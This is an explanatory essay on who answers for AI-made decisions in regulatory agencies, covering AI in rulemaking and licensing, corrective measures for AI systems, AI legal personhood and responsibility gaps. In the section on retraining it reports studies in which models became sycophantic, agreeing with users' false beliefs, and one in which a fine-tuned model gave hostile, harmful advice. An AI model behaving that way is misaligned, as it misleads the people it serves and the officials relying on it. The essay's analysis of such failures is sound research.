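# Accountability for AI Decisions in Public Regulatory Agencies

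## What do regulatory agencies decide, and where does AI come in?

A regulatory agency is a public body with legal power over some field of activity, such as air travel, pesticides or share trading. A legislature passes a statute in broad terms, and the agency fills in the detail and applies it to particular people and firms. Examples in the United States include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and most countries have close equivalents. For most of these agencies' history, officials made nearly all of the decisions themselves. If an official decided badly, a manager could correct, retrain or dismiss them, and the person affected could appeal. AI systems now do part of the work, which raises the question of who must explain a bad decision, to whom, and what should happen afterwards.

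### The four kinds of decision

An agency makes a rule when it writes a binding requirement for everyone in its field, such as a limit on a pollutant. US agencies normally do this under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute on how federal agencies must act. The agency publishes a proposed rule with a long explanatory preamble, invites comments from anyone, answers the significant ones, and publishes a final rule with its reasons. Nearly every step involves reading or writing a lot of text, so a language model could help at many points. One EPA regional office is piloting a tool that summarises public comments and drafts replies, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA’s Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). Another EPA system, already in use, ranks scientific papers for the staff who revise national air quality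 standards.

A licence is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The agency considers a single applicant and approves, refuses, or approves with conditions. For example, a manufacturer must register a pesticide with the EPA before selling it, and must submit supporting studies. The EPA plans to use AI to extract data from registration documents so that staff can compare submissions. It is also looking into using AI to summarise and evaluate some of the required studies, which would bring AI much closer to the decision itself.

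Agencies cannot visit every site, so they have to choose which firms to inspect. An inspection takes up a firm's time even though it is not a punishment, and violations go unfound where nobody inspects. The EPA uses a model trained on past compliance records to rank large producers of hazardous waste for inspection and enforcement. The SEC uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and possible insider trading, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a study for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure.

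Penalties include fines, orders to stop and the loss of a licence. The EPA is preparing a system for its lead-paint programme that would search leases, as well as documents, photographs and videos of renovation work, for signs of a violation. The agency intends to have AI draft enforcement actions later. It says the final determination is "inherently a government function".

### Drafting, recommending and deciding

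The EPA's examples differ in how directly the AI system determines the outcome. An AI system can prepare material for an official, recommend a result, or produce the result itself. All three are possible for every kind of regulatory decision.

| Decision | AI drafts or sorts | AI recommends | AI decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a rule | Summarises comments; writes a first version of the preamble | Marks existing rules for repeal | Produces the text of a rule that an official signs unread |
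| Granting or refusing a licence | Extracts data from the application | Proposes approval or refusal | Issues the licence or the refusal |
| Choosing whom to inspect | Assembles a file on each site | Ranks sites by predicted risk | Sends inspectors their schedule |
| Imposing a penalty | Writes a draft notice of violation | Proposes a fine of a certain size | Issues a fixed fine for a late filing |

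An automated decision takes effect without a person meaningfully considering the case. In an AI-assisted decision, an official decides after receiving an AI system's recommendation, score or draft. An official who signs three hundred refusals in an hour is not meaningfully considering each case, so those refusals are automated decisions, even if the agency's procedures call them something else.

Which side of the line a decision falls on depends little on how advanced the software is. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts government systems into five classes, from hand-coded rules through several kinds of machine learning to agentic systems. Its example of the simplest class is a program that refuses a benefit to anyone unemployed for more than six months. Such a program needs no machine learning and anyone can read its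 logic, but it could still discriminate against women who had taken maternity leave. Rystrøm and colleagues also warn that a label such as "suggesting" is too broad, since a suggestion can be a single risk score or several paragraphs of argument, which an official would have to check in quite different ways.

Sorting is usually the safest use of AI, but it can still affect an outcome. If a summary of ten thousand comments leaves out a serious objection, the official who writes the rule may never learn of it. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, points out that an agency may be unable to validate such a summary without having people read the comments themselves. A lawyer can easily check a model's conclusion that a rule fits the holding of one court case, but checking a conclusion that it fits all relevant precedent is much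 harder and may take as long as doing the research from scratch.

The US government classes an AI use as "high-impact", and requires it to meet minimum risk-management practices, if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. The EPA does not class its comment-summary pilot as high-impact because, it says, the summaries are not the principal basis for any decision or action. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings Institution fellow, called the definition "extremely narrow" in FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be far easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. Friedler's test would cover many more systems, including some trivial ones, but an agency could not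 avoid it by saying that an official makes the final decision.

### How much agencies use AI

The broadest official count of AI uses comes from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. Its 2025 inventory, completed in April 2026, lists 3,611 uses, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). A study for the Administrative Conference found 157 in 2020. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, accounts for some of the growth. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that reported generative uses at the 11 agencies it examined rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

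The rate of growth is uncertain. Government Executive reports a 105% rise over 2024, from a base of 1,757 uses. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) gives 69%, which implies a base of over 2,100. Some of the increase also comes from changes in what agencies report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 largely because it began to list research projects, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that its actual use had not changed much.

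A system can be listed in the inventory without making any decisions. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the uses for which agencies reported a stage were still in a pilot or earlier, and about 9% of all entries describe systems that agencies have retired. Agencies marked 445 uses as high-impact, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs, which mainly provides health care and benefits. The numbers are small among regulators. The EPA's inventory has 82 items, many of them for routine tasks such as scheduling and comparing documents, and only one deployed high-impact use, the hazardous-waste model. National Law Review described the agency's adoption of AI as "much more aspirational than real" as of April 2026. Across the government, more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the risk information that OMB requires.

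Most of the AI uses that agencies have disclosed in rulemaking involve sorting or summarising. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a proposed rule, and the Department of Transportation uses AI to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, as Lee (2026) reported in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. The Treasury has reported a more ambitious tool that can identify regulations for repeal and draft the documents.

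The Department of Transportation wants AI to write rules as well. In January 2026 ProPublica described a demonstration at which a presenter told staff that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said at a later meeting that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft an FAA rule that was unpublished at the time. Two of the administration's technology officials were sceptical of the department's claim to lead the field, and one attributed it to marketing.

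Outsiders have no good way to find out which rules were made with the help of AI. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes any use of AI in rulemaking, notes that Congress has required agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses since 2022. But the inventories list tools. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, complains that agencies do not acknowledge AI in specific rulemakings, in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026). A firm that wanted to challenge a rule because AI wrote its reasoning would first need to know that it had, and AI-generated text can go undetected.

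### The deregulation tool at the housing department

A tool at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) came closer to making policy. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that the Trump administration set up in 2025, created the tool. DOGE planned to run about 200,000 federal regulations through it and delete roughly half of them. Thubron, citing a Washington Post report, writes in *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* that by July 2025 the tool had produced "decisions" on 1,083 sections of HUD's regulations in under two weeks. One HUD employee said the output wrongly stated in several places that the people who drafted the regulations had misunderstood the law.

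FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes the procedure, based on documents that the legal group Democracy Forward later obtained. The tool, SweetREX, goes through each regulation and recommends that HUD keep it, delete it or delete part of it. Attorneys review the suggestions, and agency staff make the final decision. By this account, every repeal would be an AI-assisted decision. Under the instructions, however, elimination was "the default case", and staff who disagreed had to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. Agreeing with the tool required no explanation, so under a tight deadline its recommendation could become close to a decision.

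The outcome is unclear. A person familiar with the documents told FedScoop that they do not show whether HUD has written or rescinded any rule based on the tool's advice, and HUD's public inventory does not list SweetREX. Brookings notes that the federal figures leave out DOGE's uses of AI, so they omit some of the projects that most need watching.

### What accountability means

In politics, "accountability" often means little more than good government. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition that scholars of public administration still use. Under this definition, accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend its conduct, and the forum can question the actor and judge that conduct. The actor may face consequences depending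 on the judgement.

The consequences can include bad publicity or the forum blocking or amending the actor's decision. They need not be formal, and the forum need not actually impose them, but they must be possible. Otherwise, the actor is only supplying information. Bovens argues that transparency alone is not accountability, because publishing information does not oblige any particular body to examine it. By this standard, an AI inventory is useful for accountability but does not provide it on its own.

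A forum can be a superior, a minister, a parliament, an audit office or a court. In internal supervision, the agency checks, corrects and controls the people and systems that decide for it. The forum is a manager, who can review hundreds of an official's cases, ask why so many went wrong, and order retraining or discipline. In a legal challenge, an affected person or firm contests a decision through an appeal or court case. The agency is the actor, the forum is a court or tribunal, and the consequence usually falls on the decision, which the court may set aside or send back.

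Courts in such cases often confine themselves to judicial review, which means they consider whether the decision was lawful, not whether they would have made the same one. A court can therefore uphold a poor licence refusal that ought to worry a supervisor, and it can strike down a sensible refusal because the agency didn't give adequate reasons. In either relationship, Bovens's actor is a person or an organisation. An AI system is neither, so someone else has to explain its errors.

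Many of the best-documented failures of automated government concern benefits, grants and immigration. In 2025, DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to say in fewer than 120 characters whether each of a set of humanities grants fell under diversity, equity and inclusion, which officials were targeting for cuts. A lawsuit over the cancelled grants revealed this, according to Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. FedScoop's *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (2026) reported that in September 2026 HUD was preparing a tool to analyse every check that its grant recipients write. These cases are relevant to regulators because much the same public law governs regulators and other agencies. An agency must stay within its statutory powers, follow a fair procedure and give reasons, whether it is refusing to approve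 a pesticide or to pay a pension. Karanicolas, writing about enforcement, likewise thought most of his conclusions applied equally to other high-impact uses. One difference is that benefits claimants often cannot afford a lawyer, while chemical companies usually can.

### An invented licensing agency

Suppose an agency licenses small building contractors. Contractors cannot trade without a licence, and to apply they send in proof of qualifications, insurance and past work. The agency handles 50,000 applications a year. It used to employ 50 officials, who decided 1,000 cases each. Now one AI system reads every application and produces a decision with reasons, and ten officials review its decisions before they take effect.

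Each reviewer has 5,000 cases a year. Over 220 working days of seven and a half hours, that leaves about 20 minutes per case if the reviewer does nothing else. Officials used to have about 100. Twenty minutes may be plenty for a routine approval, but it is probably too little to work through a disputed foreign qualification from the original documents. The agency would describe all 50,000 decisions as AI-assisted, but how many of them are depends on what the ten reviewers do in the time they have.

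A single mistake can also affect more people under the new arrangement. Suppose 3% of applicants hold foreign qualifications, and one official under the old system misread the rule on recognising them. That mistake would have harmed about 30 applicants a year, while the other 49 officials applied the rule correctly. If the AI system misreads the rule, the error can affect all 1,500 such applicants, and the agency no longer has other officials' differing decisions to compare with.

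## What would it mean to discipline, retrain or dismiss an AI system?

When an official keeps misreading the rule on foreign qualifications, a manager can explain the rule again, send the official on a course, give the foreign cases to someone else, issue a reprimand or begin a dismissal. Each of these measures has a rough technical counterpart for an AI system. But a measure against a person often serves several purposes, and its counterpart usually serves only one or two of them.

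### What the measures achieve with officials

Retraining corrects a fault, such as an official's misunderstanding of a rule, without requiring the manager to blame anyone. Dismissal protects the public because the official no longer decides cases, whether or not they improve. Discipline, meaning a formal penalty for misconduct, works mainly by influencing later behaviour. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Imposing a sanction* lists six penalties, from a reprimand through fines and demotion to termination. The Commission wants a penalty to make clear to the employee that the behaviour was unacceptable, and to deter both that employee and everyone else. It also wants penalties to be proportionate, since a lenient one is unlikely to change behaviour and a harsh one will seem unfair.

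Disciplining an official gives only limited help to the person harmed. According to the Australian Government Solicitor (2021), the main purposes of Australia's misconduct rules are to protect the public, maintain proper standards and keep public confidence in the service. If an official wrongly refuses a builder a licence, the builder gains nothing directly when the agency fines that official. The builder may still want an explanation, an apology and some sign that the agency took the mistake seriously, and a disciplinary process can provide part of that.

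Civil services usually treat bad work differently from bad conduct. The Queensland Government's *Discipline (Directive 05/23)* requires a chief executive to go through performance management before disciplining an employee for poor performance. An official who refused hundreds of qualified builders because of a misunderstanding would therefore get help before facing a penalty, while one who refused them because they hadn't paid a bribe could expect discipline straight away. The harm to the builders is the same, but in the second case the agency has learned that the official is corrupt.

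In the United States, agencies choose penalties for misconduct by weighing the Douglas factors, twelve considerations from the 1981 case *Douglas v. Veterans Administration*. The case was before the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees. The Board drew the factors from earlier court rulings and its predecessor's decisions, and still uses them to judge whether a penalty is unreasonable, according to its *Determining the Penalty*. The FAA, a large regulator, has written the factors into its own personnel system, according to the Department of Energy's *The Douglas Factors*.

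The first Douglas factor is how serious the offence was and how it relates to the employee's duties. This includes whether the employee acted intentionally, inadvertently, maliciously or for gain, and how often it happened, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Prisons' Disciplinary System* (2004). The second is the employee's job level, including any supervisory role and contact with the public. The rest include the employee's disciplinary and work record, whether the agency had made the rule clear, how it has treated similar cases, mitigating circumstances, the potential for rehabilitation, and whether a lighter penalty would deter the conduct. FEDweek's *The Douglas Factors and Federal Employee Discipline* describes the aim as penalties that are reasonable, consistent and defensible.

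About half of this list makes sense for an AI system. An agency can ask how serious the errors were, how often they occurred and how well the system had worked before. It can also ask whether the system's written instructions were clear and, in place of the potential for rehabilitation, whether a repair passes its tests. Malice, personal gain and stress at work have no obvious counterpart, and neither do judgements of character, which can matter a good deal. The Merit Protection Commissioner's *Operating environment a relevant consideration* describes an Australian employee who had misrecorded their attendance for six months and got little credit for trustworthiness because they lacked an "intrinsic motivation to do the right thing". Deterrence is also hard to apply, since it assumes someone who will behave better to avoid a penalty.

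### The nearest measures for an AI system

SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026), an opinion piece from the security industry, proposes a graded scale of restrictions for AI agents, modelled on how owners treat dogs. A reliable agent works with light oversight. One that has taken an unauthorised action goes on probation, with a narrower scope and closer monitoring. One that has done serious harm is permanently removed from service, though investigators keep a copy of its configuration. The purpose is to protect other people from "a demonstrated pattern of harm", not to punish the agent. The six main measures available to a regulator are also mostly aimed at protection and repair.

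| Measure | Nearest measure for an official | Does it protect the public? | Does it correct the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | Suspension from duty | Yes, while it lasts | No |
| Return to an earlier version | None | If the earlier version lacks the fault | If the fault came with an update |
| Narrower permissions | Reassignment of duties | Yes, in the cases it covers | No |
| Changed instructions | Written guidance | If the new instructions work | Often, where a rule was missing or unclear |
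| Further training | Retraining | If the training works | Sometimes, with possible side effects |
| Replacement | Dismissal and a new appointment | If the new system lacks the fault | No, but the agency may be rid of it |

Suspension is the quickest measure. The agency stops the system and has its own staff decide the cases. Suspending an official is partly meant to penalize them through the loss of standing and sometimes pay, but suspension doesn't penalize a program. It burdens the staff who take over and the applicants who wait longer. An agency that has let most of its officials go may therefore be unable to suspend its system for more than a few days.

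An AI system can be returned to an earlier version, but a human official cannot. This is useful because the vendor of a hosted model can change the model without asking the agency. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and restored the old version within days because the new one flattered users too heavily.

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it fail on questions it used to answer correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied five updates to small open models, each of which raised average accuracy by between 4 and 20 percentage points. On one set of up to 500 programming problems, each new version failed on between 17 and 40 that its predecessor had solved. On a school-level arithmetic problem about a teacher's weekly takings, an old version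 gave the correct answer, $7,425, and the new one gave $2,925. Returning to the old version would restore those answers but lose the improvements. Sheng and Lu also tried sending only the riskiest 10% of questions to the old version. Of the three examples they discuss, one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points. The other two did not, because the old version also got some questions wrong that the new one could answer.

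An agency can narrow an AI system's permissions by taking away some of its cases or powers. For example, it could let the system approve licences but not refuse them, or remove one class of licence from its work. This is probably the best immediate response when staff know where the errors are, but it is of little use when they don't.

Changing the instructions is easy and reversible. A language model receives written instructions along with each case, and the agency can add a missing rule or clarify an ambiguous one. But the change can affect more than the agency intended. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) instructed two models to be warmer towards users, without retraining them. When users stated a mistaken belief along with their question, error rates rose by up to 14 percentage points in one model and 12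 in the other. The effect was weaker and less consistent than that of training, but an agency would still need to test the system's other decisions after rewriting a paragraph about tone.

Replacement looks most like dismissal, but an agency could pay for a new system and get the same fault, because two vendors may sell products that run on the same underlying model. Dismissing a person doesn't carry this risk. Replacement has some deterrent effect on the vendor that loses the contract and on its competitors, but not on the system itself, which has nothing to lose.

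None of the six measures involves condemning anyone or answering to the person harmed. A language model can write a fluent apology to a builder, but it would defend the refusal just as fluently if asked. The apology has to come from the agency, because an apology means something when the person or body giving it accepts the fault and will act on it.

### The same 400 errors, from an official and from a system

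Suppose one of the invented licensing agency's 50 officials gets 40% of their 1,000 cases wrong, while the other 49 each get 2% of theirs wrong. That official makes 400 errors and the other 49 make 980 between them. Now suppose the AI system decides all the cases instead, and gets 40% wrong among the 1,000 applications a year for demolition licences and 2% wrong among the other 49,000. It also makes 400 errors in the first group and 980 in the second. The agency's overall error rate is about 2.8% either way, so a manager could not tell from that figure which problem the agency had.

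If the manager dismisses the official, each of the other 49 takes on about 20 extra cases. At their usual error rate, they will get about 20 of those 1,000 cases wrong next year, down from 400. Nobody has to find out why the official did so badly. The agency still has to correct the old errors, but they are all in the 1,000 files with the official's name on them.

Withdrawing the AI system would also stop the errors on demolition licences. But the agency would lose a system that gets 98% of the other decisions right, and the ten remaining reviewers, working at the old pace, could decide only 10,000 of the 50,000 applications. A narrower restriction makes more sense. One reviewer could decide all 1,000 demolition applications without the system, while the other nine each review about 5,400 of its decisions, spending 18 minutes on each instead of 20. This would limit the harm but would not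 correct the fault in the system.

To repair the system, the agency needs to know what causes its errors. It may be wrong in a random 40% of demolition cases, or in nearly every case with a particular feature, such as insurance through a trade association. If it has misread the insurance rule, the same fault may affect roofing and scaffolding licences. The error rate there could still look normal if fewer applicants have that kind of insurance.

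The search for past errors therefore has to go beyond the 1,000 demolition files and cover every decision in which a faulty version of the system applied the insurance rule, including decisions from earlier years. It also has to cover approvals, since a builder who wrongly received a licence has no reason to complain. How the agency should treat decisions that have become final is partly a legal question. If other agencies use the same model with similar instructions, they may need to search as well.

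An AI system has some advantages over an official when errors need correcting. Once staff know which feature causes the errors, a database query may find most of the affected applicants in minutes. The agency can run old applications through the repaired system to see which results change, if it has kept the applications and a record of which version decided each one. A successful repair also applies to all later cases, whereas retraining one official does not correct the others. These advantages depend on the repair not changing anything else in the system.

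### What further training can damage

Training a language model further on one task can make it worse at others, because it adjusts the numerical weights that the model uses for all its work. The risk is lower with an official, who would not usually get worse at checking qualifications after a course on insurance rules.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher measured a side effect of this kind in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), the later version of their study of warmth. They took real conversations between people and language models, rewrote the models' replies in a warmer style while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models, from a small open one to GPT-4o, on the results. They then asked the original and warm versions the same questions: 500 each on general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 on conspiracy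 theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked its marking against human judgements.

The original models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, and by about 11 points when the user had stated a wrong belief, so the warm models were especially likely to agree with people who were mistaken. Four of the five warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

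Training itself was probably not the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than before. For a licensing agency, the obvious danger is retraining a system to write kinder refusal letters. Applicants make claims about their own qualifications, and a system that had become more likely to agree with people might start accepting false ones. The experiment used short questions, not licence applications, so the size of the effect in an agency is unknown.

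If the licensing system tends to reverse correct refusals when applicants protest, the agency can train it to stand firm, but this opposite correction can also make it less responsive to evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of training on four small open models. It measured how often a model dropped a right answer under mere pressure, and how often it corrected a wrong answer after seeing real evidence. In one fact-checking test, the training reduced giving in to pressure by 32.9 percentage points, but it also reduced correction in response to evidence by 48.9 to 53.7 points, depending on how the researchers presented the evidence. A licensing system with this problem would keep refusing an applicant who had sent in the missing certificate.

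Training the same model to both resist pressure and respond to evidence worked much better. In that test, giving in to pressure fell by 26.4 points without making the model less responsive to evidence. But the trade-off remained for some other combinations of model and test. An agency that trains its system to resist pressure should at least include examples where the applicant turns out to be right.

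Teaching a model new facts can also make it less accurate on facts it already knew. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model's accuracy on a separate set of facts it already knew reached 93% early in training, then fell by about 15 points as it learned unfamiliar facts. Accuracy did not fall when the researchers left out the unfamiliar facts. This is a reason to put a new licensing rule in the system's instructions, where staff can edit or delete it, rather than train it into the model.

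Retraining can have side effects with no visible connection to the task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the answers contained security flaws that nobody had asked for or mentioned. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers 20% of the time, such as advice to hire a hitman, while the original model never did. Training on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had explicitly requested, did not have this effect. Betley and colleagues cite similar results from other groups that used subtly harmful medical and legal advice. A licensing agency is unlikely to train a model on insecure code, but its archive of past decisions may well contain bad reasoning that nobody has marked as bad.

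These experiments were designed to find damage, and ordinary training often causes less of it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 30 models before and after further training by their developers, question by question, on 12 public tests. The share of right answers that became wrong was mostly low to moderate, and much lower than earlier research had suggested. Many models also became substantially better at mathematics. So agencies can reasonably retrain a system, provided they check what else has changed. *CapTrack* (2026), another large comparison, found particularly strong changes in models' robustness and default behaviour, so testing factual knowledge alone is not enough.

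Average accuracy can hide nearly all of the decisions that change when a system is retrained. In *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained a small model on 256 medical questions and tested it on four other tasks. On average, 3.56% of its answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% went from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. At the same rates, retraining would change 1,780 of the licensing agency's 50,000 decisions from right to wrong and 1,805 from wrong to right. A manager who looked only at the total would see an improvement of 25 cases. The agency should run both versions on the same applications, compare the results case by case, and have someone read the cases where the decisions differ.

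### Punishment and legal personality

Developers sometimes speak of penalising a model. In reinforcement learning, a common form of training, a bad output gets a low score, and the training process adjusts the model to make such outputs less likely. This is closer to retraining than to punishment, because it changes the system directly without relying on it to fear a penalty. Some scholars want the law to impose duties and sanctions on AI systems themselves.

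Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue for sanctioning AI agents themselves by comparing them to employees. If a Wal-Mart employee kills someone, the law may hold the company liable, but it also acts against the employee, who knew the plan and could have refrained. The company could not have watched every employee all day. They expect users of AI agents to be in a similar position, because even a careful user will often not know what an agent is about to do, and monitoring all its decisions would cost more than the agent saves. But agents pursue goals, so if the law punishes harm by setting those goals back, a competent agent will avoid causing it. The argument does not require the agent to be conscious.

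A sanction has to reach the right agent, which is difficult when AI agents can copy themselves, merge and disappear. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a kind of company that people own and AI systems run. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and face lawsuits in its own name. Its AI managers would act through a secure digital certificate, so that anyone could trace an action to the A-corp and its human owners. Because an AI system needs resources to achieve almost any goal, the managers would have a reason to keep out AI systems with other goals and to avoid harm that would cost the A-corp damages.

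Other proposals are mainly about compensation. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025), the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" in 2017 so that victims would have someone to claim against even if nobody could trace an AI system's harmful act to a particular human fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) compares AI systems with no identifiable owner to ships, which authorities can arrest and claimants can sue directly.

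*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) answers the common objection that an entity without consciousness cannot have legal status by pointing out that companies, trusts and states all have it. That is a good answer about legal status, but it doesn't show that punishment would work. Fining a company changes its behaviour because the people who own and manage it don't want to lose money or their jobs. Fining an A-corp would change its behaviour only if its AI managers responded to losses similarly, and reliably enough for the law to depend on it.

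*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that an AI agent has no body to imprison and can copy its information elsewhere. Punishing a whole model, such as every copy of GPT-5, would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong. The A-corp partly avoids these problems, because a court could take its money, which the agent cannot duplicate, without affecting other users of the same model. But if the fault lies in the model, the other copies have it too and may harm people if they are left in use.

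Legal personality could also protect the people behind an AI system from liability, as Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank argues in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026). AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could divide a business among many of them, each with very little money to pay claims. A defect in the underlying model could then cause harm through all of them at once, while the developer, who is best placed to prevent it, would bear only a small fraction of the cost. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold an A-corp's owners responsible where they could reasonably have prevented the harm. That would help against a careless owner, but it would not make a developer pay for a defect the owner didn't know about.

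Courts and governments have so far shown little support for giving AI systems legal personality. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* reports that a range of recent bodies have considered and rejected the idea, and that a 2021 survey of US court decisions found little support for it among judges. In September 2026, Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel was introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that personhood for frontier AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous, and recommend, among other measures, that natural persons keep control.

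The argument for A-corps applies poorly to a regulatory agency, whatever their merits in business. Arbel and colleagues have in mind agents that work for long periods without supervision, hold resources and develop goals that their users don't share. The builders' licensing system decides the applications the agency gives it, and the agency can read every decision and stop the system at any time. The system owns nothing, so any fine would come out of the agency's budget, and changing its instructions would alter its behaviour more directly than threatening it. The most useful part of the proposal for an agency is the link from each action to an identifiable person. An agency can have that without creating a new kind of legal person, by recording which version made each decision and which official authorised its use.

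## If the system cannot be blamed, which person or body should answer?

An agency can record which official authorised each version of its AI system. The record does not settle whether that official deserves blame when the system wrongly refuses a licence to a builder, because the official did not choose that refusal and may never have heard of the builder. Some philosophers conclude that nobody deserves blame in such cases, and call this a responsibility gap.

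### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument goes back to Andreas Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. With one premise that later writers spelled out more fully, it runs as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine is not a fit object of blame.
3. When a learning machine causes harm, no person had enough knowledge of what it would do, or enough control over it.
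4. So nobody deserves blame for the harm.

Matthias starts from ordinary objects. If someone burns their house down while using a candle properly, they are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The manufacturer says how the product will behave, and anyone who uses it on those terms accepts the results. Learning machines upset this arrangement. A programmer can inspect and correct every line of a conventional program, but can only infer from tests what a neural network has learned. If the machine keeps learning in use, its behaviour also depends on events the manufacturer never saw. In one of Matthias's examples, an adaptive lift behaves in a way its manufacturer could not have predicted, leaving an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting.

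Knowledge and control are reasonable conditions for blame, but the knowledge need not be very specific. In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) argues that ignorance excuses an official only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An oil executive who did not foresee that a particular crew would skip a safety step can still be blamed if the executive should have known such mistakes were probable, for instance because the crew had strong incentives to finish quickly.

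The premise that machines cannot properly be blamed is fairly secure. John Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, doubts that robots have the beliefs and intentions that culpability requires. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, give a reason that does not depend on a machine's inner workings. A developer can make a program respond to penalties, but the developer, an operator or an attacker can just as easily remove that response.

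The premise about knowledge and control is the weakest. An obvious objection is that the people who deploy a machine often know how frequently it will fail. Matthias rejected this objection in a footnote, arguing that a statistic about how well 97% of lifts perform is no guarantee against errors and so is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

That is true of any single error, but somebody still decides to deploy the system. Suppose tests show that the licensing system gets 2% of cases wrong. The official who approves it for 50,000 applications a year is accepting about 1,000 wrong decisions, without knowing which ones they will be. The official could have kept more reviewers, left the difficult licences to staff, or refused to deploy the system. If the staff it replaced also got 2% wrong, the choice may be easy to defend. If they got 0.5% wrong, the official has accepted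 750 extra errors a year and should have a good reason for doing so.

In other footnotes, Matthias similarly concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without proper warnings, and that a society can knowingly adopt a risky technology because it expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He also discusses a program that diagnoses lung cancer, and says that having an expert check each diagnosis is no solution because the program is meant for places with no senior pathologist. The licensing agency is in a different position because it had 50 officials who could decide these cases, and somebody chose to keep only ten.

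A small gap remains where builders are harmed although nobody was careless. Suppose the agency tested its system carefully on every type of licence, but the sample happened to contain no insurance certificates from one trade association, and the system misreads them. A similar gap arises when a conscientious official accepts an excellent forgery, so the problem is not unique to AI.

### The wish to see somebody punished

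Danaher distinguishes compensation from punishment. If a robot injures someone and nobody was at fault, the law can still make the manufacturer pay through strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, or a public insurance fund can pay. Punishment is harder to arrange. On the retributive view, people should be punished because they deserve it and in proportion to what they did. Danaher thinks deserving punishment requires intention, recklessness or gross negligence, not just ordinary carelessness.

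Yet people who suffer harm want to see somebody punished. Danaher cites experiments in which people punished rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and others in which they based punishments on what the offender deserved rather than on deterrence. After the 2008 financial crisis, fining banks did not satisfy people who wanted individual bankers punished. Danaher expects the desire for punishment to go unfulfilled more often as robots cause more of the harm, and he calls this a retribution gap.

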